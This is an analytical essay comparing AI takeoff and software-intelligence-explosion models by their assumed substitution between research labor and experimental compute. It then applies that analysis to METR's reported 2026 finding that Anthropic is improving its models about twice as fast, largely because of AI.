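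*Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out the model's three CES functions, which cover goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines capital, human labor and effective compute, and AI takes over more tasks as effective compute grows. Across many runs with randomly drawn parameters, the median date for AI that could do all cognitive work was 2045, and the median takeoff lasted 3.6 years. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, the model gives median dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which documents a later model.

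Epoch AI's GATE has a similar structure. In both models, research input depends on the share of tasks AI can do, the compute that runs AI workers and the compute available for experiments. With GATE's median parameters, 2034 is the first year in which AI can do almost everything people can.

Both models depend heavily on the elasticity τ, which measures how well one task can replace another. Under Tadepalli's formula for the limit on research labor, if τ is 0.5, AI that does 20% of research tasks can raise total labor at most 1.6-fold, and AI that does 80% can raise it at most 25-fold. If τ is 0.8, the limits are about 3-fold and 3,000-fold. A low τ therefore delays most of the acceleration until automation is nearly complete.

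Davidson's model and GATE both continue into the period after full automation, when experiments would matter most. But *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* points out that neither Davidson nor GATE's developers claim to describe that period well.

### Forethought's two models

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts at the moment of full automation, where those models are weakest. Its main argument uses the returns to research, r, instead of a function of labor and compute. Eth and Davidson account for compute only by lowering r to between 0.5 and 2 to reflect fixed hardware, which Forethought later described as assuming a ρ of 0.

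Eth and Davidson guess that automation would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from six months to a month or two. They consider it "at least decently likely" that progress would then keep accelerating. If r were 3 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

A σ below 1 would require a much larger cut in r. Suppose σ is 0.8, compute and labor have equal weights today, and automation multiplies labor by 900. A 1% increase in labor then raises research effort by only 0.15%. Even an r of 4, the top of the original range, gives an effective return of about 0.6, so progress would slow from the start.

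The second model, in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), estimates how much progress an explosion would bring. Davidson and Thomas Houlden use the earlier growth equation with a Cobb–Douglas function for research effort. This sets σ to 1, which they call an important assumption. Their median values correspond to a compute share of 0.5, a λ of 0.6 and a φ of 0.75. They measure software by how useful an improvement is compared with running more copies of the AI, and estimate that by this measure it has recently doubled every three months.

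Full automation in this model means 900 times the labor, the same increase that Forethought's interviewers asked researchers to imagine. Davidson and Houlden collected estimates of how much this would speed up software progress, mostly from the surveys and interviews described in the previous section. The estimates ranged from 5 to 28 times, excluding one for a more capable AI. They chose a median of 8, partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

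They also assume that software can improve only so far. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 calculations by adulthood, while they assume that training the first AI able to automate research will take 10^28. AI could therefore become 10,000 times more efficient before it learns as efficiently as people, and they guess that much larger gains are possible beyond that. In total, they estimate that efficiency could rise by a factor of 10^6 to 10^16 before reaching the limit, and they admit that this involves a lot of guesswork.

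Across many runs with random values for four parameters, the model produced at least three years of AI progress at the recent pace within one year 57% of the time, and at least ten years 18% of the time. Recent progress came from both software and hardware, but the model counts only software gains, so three years of AI progress means six years of software progress. Allowing for the time it takes to train new models barely changes the results. Starting from today's AI and adding automation gradually raises the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 18% to 32%, though this version also uses more optimistic parameters.

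Cobb–Douglas also affects one of their inputs. Their median return to labor alone is 1.2, just above the 1 needed for acceleration. They start from an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision and raise it to 4 to include new capabilities and better ways of using trained models. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have new scales of hardware to explore, and to 1.2 because returns decline as software improves.

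Davidson and Houlden's cut from 4 to 3 is smaller than their own function implies. With a compute share of one-half, and compute growing at least as fast as labor, compute accounted for at least half of past progress, so the figure should fall to 2 or less. The remaining steps would reduce a 2 to about 0.8, and progress would slow after the initial jump. Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller cut partly by arguing that the most important experiments are near-frontier ones, whose number hasn't grown. If so, growth in experiments contributed little to past progress, and there is less to subtract.

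### Rerunning the median case with other elasticities

Users can set four parameters in Forethought's online tool, but not σ. The equations are simple enough to recalculate with a CES function. In the table below, labor rises 900-fold on the first day and then doubles whenever software does, while compute stays fixed. The compute share is one-half at today's mix of inputs. Ideas get harder to find as software nears its limit, at the rate that reproduces Forethought's declining returns when σ is 1. A year of AI progress equals eight doublings of software, and the limit is 88 doublings away.

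| σ | Initial speed of software progress (recent pace = 1) | What happens next | Years of AI progress in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | slows at once | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.5 | slows at once | 1 |
| 1 | 7.7 | rises to about 10, then slows | 4 |
| 2 | 27 | accelerates until more than halfway to the limit | 10 |

At σ = 1, the initial speed is 7.7, close to the median of 8 that Forethought chose on other grounds. This suggests that the recalculation is faithful to the original.

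Two of Forethought's conclusions no longer hold if σ is 0.8 instead of 1. Progress does not accelerate after the initial jump, and the first year does not bring three years of progress. AI improves about as fast as it does now, because faster software progress makes up for the halt in hardware progress. At σ = 0.5, a year of fully automated research yields only about as much software progress as a year does today.

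The three-year result is very sensitive to σ. With the other values at their medians, it requires a σ of about 0.98 or more. At ρ = −0.2, the bottom of the range Forethought prefers in its note on bottlenecks, the first year brings 1.1 years of progress. Fixing the initial speed at 8, as Forethought does, instead of calculating it from the added labor, raises this to only 1.6 years.

At σ = 2, ten years of progress in one year becomes the median outcome instead of an unlikely one. The first three years' worth would take about two weeks. Training a large model can take longer than that, so this isn't believable as a forecast, but it shows how little in the model, apart from limited substitution, would hold progress back.

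These results come from single runs, so they don't show how likely each outcome is. Even at σ = 0.8, some random draws with high returns and a distant limit would produce three years of progress in one year. At σ = 1, raising the compute share from one-half to two-thirds reduces the first year's progress to about 1.5 years.

The table also assumes that better algorithms don't reduce the compute that experiments need. In *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, another model with fixed hardware, new ideas raise the productivity of both compute and labor. If they raise both equally, even σ = 0.5 gives almost ten years of progress in the first year. Research starts only 1.5 times as fast as today but keeps accelerating because the productivity of both inputs continues to rise.

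### AI 2027 and its successor

Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast takeoff for AI 2027 without a production function. They start from a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at an AI company can, but much faster and more cheaply. In the scenario, it arrives in March 2027. They estimate how long human researchers would need to get from there to each later milestone without additional compute, then divide that time by how much AI would speed up the work.

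The human researchers would need well over a century to reach superintelligence, according to *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, an essay critical of the forecast. Under Amdahl's law, speeding up one part of a process doesn't reduce the time the other parts take. The table shows the assumed speed-ups, as listed in the essay, and the lowest σ that would allow each one. These σ values assume a compute share of one-half, unlimited labor and no change in how much researchers learn from an experiment.

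| Milestone | Assumed speed-up | Lowest σ that allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5× | 0.70 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25× | 0.82 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250× | 0.89 |
| Superintelligence | 2,000× | 0.92 |

A σ of 0.7, the highest estimate for US manufacturing, is barely high enough for the first speed-up and too low for the others. But Kokotajlo and Lifland expect much of the gain to come from better judgment about which experiments to run, which can raise the maximum possible speed-up. Their forecast therefore depends less on abundant labor, and more on how far judgment can improve, than it appears from the table.

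They and their colleagues replaced this model in December 2025. With median parameters, the forecast date for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* attributes about one year of the delay to experimental compute, which the old timelines model left out. Another two years came from automation having a smaller effect before the superhuman coder arrives, partly because the old model ignored the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

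The new model combines coding labor and experimental compute with a CES function. Its median ρ of −0.155 would by itself make σ about 0.87. But the function first raises labor to the power of 0.5 and compute to the power of 0.65 to allow for diminishing returns, so σ between raw labor and raw compute is between 0.91 and 0.93.

The value of ρ depends on guesses about how much research would slow with a tenth of the compute and how fast it would go with unlimited coding labor. Eli Lifland's 90% range for the speedup from unlimited labor is 2 to 201 times. If the two inputs have equal weights in the CES function, that range corresponds to a σ between 0.5 and 0.88, which covers most of the disagreement between skeptics and believers.

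Changing ρ has a modest effect on how much coding automation achieves. With equal weights, a thousand times the coding labor raises the output of experiments 1.9-fold at ρ = −1, 4.5-fold at the median of −0.155 and 5.6-fold at ρ = 0. The penalty for working in parallel already limits the gain from such a large workforce, so a compute bottleneck reduces it by less.

In the model, research effort is research taste multiplied by the output of experiments, so taste is outside the CES function and compute doesn't cap its contribution. After full automation, better taste alone can make each doubling of research speed arrive sooner than the last. Whatever the value of σ, this happens if, as AI becomes more capable, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find.

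With Lifland's parameters, 38% of simulations meet the condition. The median case does not meet it, and each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before if taste is the only thing improving. The model still allows fast takeoffs, because compute keeps growing and coding automation also contributes. It gives a 26% chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of fully automated coding and 43% within three years. Lifland raises these to 30% and 60%, partly because companies with abundant labor could move to research that needs less compute, a form of substitution the model leaves out.

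The uncertain number is now how quickly taste, or skill at choosing experiments, improves. Lifland and his colleagues estimated this rate from how quickly AI had passed through the human range of skill on other measures. The length of takeoff is very sensitive to this rate, and there is little direct evidence about whether taste follows the same pattern.

### A threshold without a production function

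Cunningham and colleagues decline to choose a function for combining labor, AI and experimental compute. They argue that its form depends on how useful extra intelligence is for research and how AI systems differ from people, both of which are poorly understood. They ask instead by how much research effort rises when AI becomes slightly more capable, which companies might be able to measure directly.

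They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models' results on many tests onto one scale. Progress sustains its own acceleration, with human staff and compute fixed, if

r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

Here r is the returns to research, and a unit of efficiency is a 2.7-fold improvement, which is an increase of one in the natural log. In past data, a 2.7-fold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 6.5 index points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that better algorithms help as much as more compute, so they use the same figure for efficiency.

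Their calibration sets r to about 1, so the threshold is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort per index point. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, which must at least double research effort for the next doubling to arrive sooner. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on this calibration Anthropic would meet the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 raised its research productivity by 15%.

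To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies from early 2025 hadn't shown a clear benefit from AI on engineering tasks. In a survey published with a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold labor uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (ln(4)/16 = 0.087). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be strengthening.

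The 9% is probably too high, because they consider the fourfold figure an overestimate and because that figure measures people's work, not research effort. Converting one to the other requires the substitution assumption they wanted to avoid. With a compute share of one-half, four times the labor doubles research effort if σ is 1 and raises it 1.6-fold if σ is 0.5. The gain per point is then 4.3% or 2.9%, respectively. Both are far below 15%, so the choice of σ hardly affects the conclusion at today's level of automation.

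The threshold is less certain, because setting r to 1 assumes that efficiency only triples each year. If efficiency grew tenfold, as Epoch AI estimates, while research inputs tripled, r would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. That would reverse the conclusion, unless we also convert the fourfold uplift into research effort. Research inputs may also have grown faster recently, which would raise the threshold.

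They also suggest estimating the gain from company spending. As with the compute share, the fraction of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers indicates how much 1% more AI labor adds to research effort. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and inference compute imply that one index point is worth 15% to 30% more AI labor. Inference for research would then have to make up at least half of all R&D spending for the gain to reach the 15% threshold.

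Nobody outside the companies knows the current share. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the fraction of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. The fraction must therefore have been 1% or less at the start, but the growth figure doesn't show how close it came to half. Cunningham and colleagues assume the share is still low compared with staff and experiments.

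Their approach avoids several disputes. A company that measured the gain per index point wouldn't need to know σ, the compute share, or whether the scarce input is raw compute or near-frontier experiments. If researchers already had to wait for chips, the measured gain would be smaller. The measurement would also include the combined effect of better judgment and more AI workers, so no one would have to decide how many average researchers a brilliant one is worth.

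But the result describes only one moment, and σ determines how quickly it goes out of date. If each index point adds 35% to effective labor, continuously compounded, and compute and labor start with equal weights, then each point initially adds 17.5% to research effort, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. About seven points later, labor has risen tenfold. The table shows the gain in research effort per point at that stage, with experimental compute fixed.

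| σ | Gain per point at first | Gain per point after a tenfold rise in labor | Still above 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17.5% | 3% | no |
| 0.8 | 17.5% | 13% | no |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% | yes |
| 2 | 17.5% | 27% | yes |

All four companies would report the same measurement on the first day, but two would soon stop accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues accept that meeting the condition once doesn't guarantee meeting it later. The gain can also rise, as it has so far, and they point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An outside observer might therefore see the gain rise for years as AI learns to do more research tasks, then fall once experiments become the constraint. Even with repeated measurements, the observer would detect the fall only as it happened.

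There is already some evidence that returns decline with more spending. In one of METR's experiments, AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found improvements cheaply at first, but progress roughly leveled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents may have run out of improvements they were able to find. A lack of chips isn't the obvious explanation, because their budget paid for both inference and experiments.

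The link from algorithms to capability could weaken too. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. On fixed hardware, capability would then stop rising however good the algorithms became. They add that researchers facing a lasting compute shortage might look for algorithms suited to small training runs, as some university laboratories already do.

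The index may also be a poor guide because only capabilities that help improve algorithms feed back into research, and these may advance faster than the broader abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI's progress in software optimization could then accelerate without a similar acceleration elsewhere. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

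### The models compared

The forecasts below measure different things, so they can't be ranked from fast to slow. The last column uses the calculations above, assuming a compute share of one-half where the calculation requires a share.

| Model | σ between labor and compute | Headline forecast | Effect of a lower σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | no single value; CES functions of capital, labor and effective compute | 3.6 years from AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could do all | a lower elasticity between tasks delays most gains until automation is nearly complete |
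| GATE | no single value; 0.61 between tasks | AI that can do almost everything by 2034 | as above |
| Forethought, March 2025 | 1, implicitly | an explosion is "decently likely" on fixed hardware | at 0.8, progress slows from the start even if r is 4 |
| Forethought, August 2025 | 1 | about 60% chance of three years' progress in one, 20% for ten years' | at 0.8, about one year's progress in one |
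| AI 2027 takeoff forecast | none stated; the survey extrapolation implies 1 | research 25 times as fast with a superhuman AI researcher | at 0.7, at most 5 times as fast unless judgment improves |
| AI Futures Project, December 2025 | 0.87, or 0.91 to 0.93 for raw inputs | 38% chance that better taste alone sustains acceleration | coding automation helps less; the condition for taste doesn't change |
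| Cunningham and colleagues | none chosen | about 9% per index point, below the 15% needed | little effect today; the gain falls faster as labor grows |

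## What the 2026 acceleration at Anthropic shows

Forecasters built these models with little data from inside a company where AI already does much of the research. METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic provides some. If Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, we might be able to use that speedup to estimate how much labor AI has added, and perhaps σ itself.

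### What METR measured

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data and interview its staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, Associated Press, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the work. The equivalent of two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks, until October 29, studying the company's test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also held about fifteen interviews.

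The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models or the assumed distribution of task difficulty. Other choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well. Adding models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. But newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more likely than a single jump. They raised the estimate from about 1.7, according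 to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR also relied on evidence that it could not publish. Most of the team settled on "about twice as fast" for tasks with clear goals, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to Bot Mutiny, METR also found that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training. The episode is therefore mainly evidence about people working with AI, not about automated research.

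### The missing evidence

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. An outsider would need this information to estimate σ.

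*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR reported no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. In particular, METR expected no significant shortage of experimental compute in that time. This forecast doesn't test the skeptics' argument, which is about what happens when the supply of chips is fixed. METR was forecasting the progress of a company that keeps buying chips. The analysis behind the forecast is also redacted.

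The exact size of the acceleration matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In a public report in August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. Anthropic was less sure in the private version, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

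### From twice the progress to ten times the labor

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses the public findings to estimate how much AI has sped up Anthropic's researchers. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

Cotra's calculation starts from effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If training compute grows at its usual rate, all of the acceleration must come from algorithms. If algorithms normally account for half of the growth in effective compute, they must improve three times as fast to double that growth (0.5 × 3 + 0.5 = 2). If they normally account for two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra widens the range to between two and three times because the overall speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

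She then assumes a Cobb–Douglas function in which labor and experimental compute matter equally. This makes research effort proportional to the square root of labor, so labor must rise by the square of the speed-up, a factor of four to nine.

Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Hiring continues at roughly its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labor to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra suggests that after several months the necessary uplift may be about tenfold. She points out that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure, saying that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

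Cotra means that each researcher does ten days of work in a day, not that the company has ten times as many researchers, who would partly duplicate each other's work.

Her last step is the least certain, and the growth equation gives a rough check on it. Suppose efficiency would normally triple in a year, λ is 1, and algorithms have improved 2.5 times as fast as normal for six months. Efficiency is then 2.3 times what it would have been, which makes each further improvement harder to find. The necessary labor uplift rises from 6.25-fold to 9-fold if r (the returns to research) is 4, 14-fold if r is 2, and 32-fold if r is 1. A tenfold uplift is therefore reasonable if returns are high or the acceleration is very recent, but it may be much too low otherwise.

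### The same inference with other elasticities

Cotra's square comes from setting σ to 1 and the compute share to one-half. The table repeats the calculation for other values of σ, without the adjustment for harder ideas. "Fixed" compute means compute that follows the path it would have taken without AI. The last column reverses the calculation, showing how much faster overall progress would be if the staff's twelvefold figure is taken literally and algorithms normally supply half of that progress.

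| σ | ρ | Labor needed to double algorithmic progress | Labor needed to triple it | Overall speed-up with 12× labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | unlimited | impossible | 1.4× |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.2× | 22× | 1.8× |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 4.5× | 12× | 2.0× |
| 1 | 0 | 4× | 9× | 2.2× |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.3× | 6× | 3.0× |

A ρ of −0.2, at the edge of the range Forethought prefers, fits a twelvefold uplift and a threefold speed-up in algorithms almost perfectly. But this is not a reliable estimate, because METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3. Every number in the last column falls within that range, so even if we knew that labor had risen exactly twelvefold, the measured acceleration would be compatible with any σ from 0.5 to 2.

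The findings count somewhat against the lowest values of σ. If algorithms improved three times as fast with compute on its old path, σ cannot be 0.5 with a compute share of one-half, because at those values extra labor can at most double the pace of improvement. But a skeptic can point to the estimate of 1.4 from all developers' models. It requires algorithms to improve only 1.8 times as fast, which is possible at σ = 0.5 with nine times the labor.

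The compute share matters just as much. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt uses a labor exponent of 0.55 and a compute exponent of 0.45. He assumes that algorithms supply two-thirds of progress, so they must improve 2.5 times as fast to double the total, which takes about 5.3 times the labor. With labor exponents of 0.7 and 0.3, which he also considers somewhat plausible, it would take 3.7 and 21 times the labor. He trusts the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold, since a function with σ below 1 could behave very differently beyond that.

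Greenblatt wrote his post in response to the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had said that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times that uplift, or about fortyfold. With Greenblatt's exponents, a fortyfold increase in labor would make progress more than five times as fast. For it to only double the pace of progress, with equal weights on labor and compute, σ would have to be about 0.6, in the middle of the range for US manufacturing. Taken literally, Anthropic's statement is therefore close to the skeptics' position. Greenblatt suspected instead that the survey figure did not match any clear definition of uplift.

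### How far to trust the staff's reports

The twelvefold figure comes from informal Slack polls in which employees voted with emoji reactions. Brinsa reports that METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had already criticized an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about risk.

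The employees may also have reported how much AI speeds up their tasks rather than how much value it adds. Cotra's inference depends on a stricter measure, one of several meanings of uplift that Redwood Research distinguishes. On this measure, a twelvefold uplift means that employees with AI are as productive as they would be without it if they did everything, including reading and meetings, 12 times as fast. Greenblatt guessed that the uplift from Mythos Preview was about 1.55 on this measure, while the survey figure at the time was 4. If the polls exaggerate by as much now, the true uplift is well below Cotra's ten.

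METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in late November, provides a firmer comparison. In this pilot, METR randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and gave each participant eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is the gain from one model over another, not the total uplift from AI, and the task had a clear goal, which suits AI labor. But the pilot shows that researchers can measure uplift directly instead of asking people to guess.

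### Tadepalli's reply

One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Those extra experiments need chips, which Tadepalli argues undermines METR's figure of 80%. If AI makes researchers more productive, each unit of experimental compute also becomes more valuable, so the company has a strong incentive to buy more.

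His argument uses Greenblatt's exponents. Suppose AI makes labor ten times as productive and the unit price of compute stays the same however much the company buys. With constant returns to scale, the company should use ten times as much compute. Labor raises research effort 3.5-fold (10^0.55) and compute raises it another 2.8-fold (10^0.45), for a tenfold gain in total. On a logarithmic scale, AI labor accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%.

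Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of his post, attributes 44 percentage points of METR's 80% to AI labor and 36 to compute. The other 20% of the acceleration at Anthropic remains unexplained.

These percentages assume that extra compute never gets more expensive. In reality, the company must outbid others for chips or take them from training and from paying customers. If each doubling of compute multiplies the cost of the next unit by 2^k, Greenblatt's exponents imply that AI labor's share of the joint gain is

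(0.55 + k) / (1 + k)

For this share to reach 80%, k must be 1.25, so the cost must rise about 2.4-fold with each doubling. That agrees with Tadepalli's figure of about 2.5. His claim that AI's share of the whole acceleration is below half is much easier to overturn. If the unexplained 20% stays as it is, AI's share reaches one-half once the cost rises by just 15% with each doubling. Chips are scarce enough to make such an increase easy to believe.

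Tadepalli adds that if labor and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even if the cost of compute quadruples with each doubling. Extra labor is then nearly useless without more compute, so the company buys compute even at a high price. But the result depends on how strong the complementarity is. With a tenfold uplift and the same weights, AI's share of the joint gain is 57% at σ = 0.5 but 79% under weaker complementarity (ρ = −0.2). Both figures count what AI would have achieved without extra compute as its share.

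The order in which we add labor and compute changes labor's share of the gain unless σ is 1, the Cobb–Douglas case. If both rise tenfold and σ is 0.5, labor accounts for 30% of the gain if we add it first and 77% if we add it after compute. We therefore can't describe AI's contribution with a single percentage unless we also say what happens to compute.

### Did research compute outgrow its trend?

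Tadepalli considers the possibility that Anthropic hasn't bought the extra compute yet. He calculates that AI's share could be 80% only if the company had made less than a third of the adjustment that is optimal in his model. He finds this hard to believe because AI companies pay close attention to how they allocate compute.

The available figures suggest that Anthropic's compute spending may have grown faster than its earlier trend. That spending has grown about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI, according to You. Steady growth already contributed to the earlier pace of progress, so only growth above the trend can explain an acceleration. Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025, including $4.1 billion on R&D. At fourfold annual growth, total spending would have reached an annual rate of about $32 billion by the third quarter of 2026, but You's estimate is close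 to $40 billion.

If two-thirds of that went to R&D, roughly the share in the first half of the year, R&D spending was about 1.4 times its trend. If all of it had gone to R&D, R&D spending would have been about twice its trend, still far from tenfold. With a tenfold labor uplift and Greenblatt's exponents, AI labor would account for about 90% of the joint gain at 1.4 times the compute and about 80% at twice the compute.

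This is only a rough check, since the figures come from sources that may define compute spending differently, and dollars are an imperfect measure of chips. Anthropic may also have moved chips from final training runs to experiments, but if its budget is divided like those of the companies that Denain and Wu studied, final runs take too small a share for this to change the result much. A smaller labor uplift would matter more. If AI has made labor four times as productive, rather than ten times, AI labor's part of the joint gain falls to between 70% and 84%.

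A lack of money probably did not hold Anthropic back. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the company's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, and he notes that more revenue pays for more compute. If chips were hard to get, experimental compute may grow faster in 2027 as orders arrive, and progress could then speed up further without any new gain from AI labor. Figures on how Anthropic divides its chips would help separate the effects of compute and AI labor. Compute allocation is one of three things Anthropic has proposed to measure for the public. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic had also planned to let METR check how it splits compute between capabilities and safety research, but dropped this part of the assessment midway.

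Tadepalli's charitable explanation for METR's 80% is that METR may have credited AI with the effects of extra compute, since that compute became worth buying only because of AI. Crediting AI this way is sensible for answering whether progress would have accelerated without AI, but it doesn't show what AI labor could do on fixed hardware, which is what matters for a software-only explosion.

### Why the episode does not reveal σ

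Because σ matters only when the ratio of labor to compute changes, extra compute quickly reduces how much the labor requirement depends on σ. The next table gives the labor needed to triple algorithmic progress when experimental compute is above its trend by various factors, assuming a compute share of one-half.

| σ | Compute 1.4× trend | Compute 2× trend | Compute 3× trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | impossible | 6× | 3× |
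| 0.71 | 9× | 4.9× | 3× |
| 0.83 | 7.4× | 4.7× | 3× |
| 1 | 6.4× | 4.5× | 3× |
| 2 | 5.2× | 4.2× | 3× |

With compute on its trend, a threefold speed-up is impossible at σ = 0.5. With twice that much compute, the same speed-up takes six times the labor at σ = 0.5 and about four times at σ = 2. To tell these two values of σ apart, we would have to know the labor uplift to within a few tens of percent, but current estimates range from less than twofold to twelvefold.

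Ordinary growth adds to the problem. Suppose that in one year AI made each researcher ten times as productive, staff grew 2.3-fold, and experimental compute grew 5.6-fold, which is 1.4 times its trend. Labor would have risen 23-fold, but the ratio of labor to compute would have risen only about fourfold. By contrast, the disagreement over an explosion concerns changes of a thousandfold or more.

Cotra warns that the acceleration could compound very quickly and says a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. The elasticity matters far more for this forecast than for explaining the past year. Suppose AI has already raised labor twelvefold and raises it another twelvefold while compute stays on its trend. With a compute share of one-half, algorithmic progress would go from 5 to 42 times its original speed at σ = 2, from 3.5 to 12 times at σ = 1, from 3 to 6.6 times at ρ =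 −0.2, and only from 1.8 to 2 times at σ = 0.5. All four paths fit the acceleration so far about equally well, because METR could measure it only loosely.
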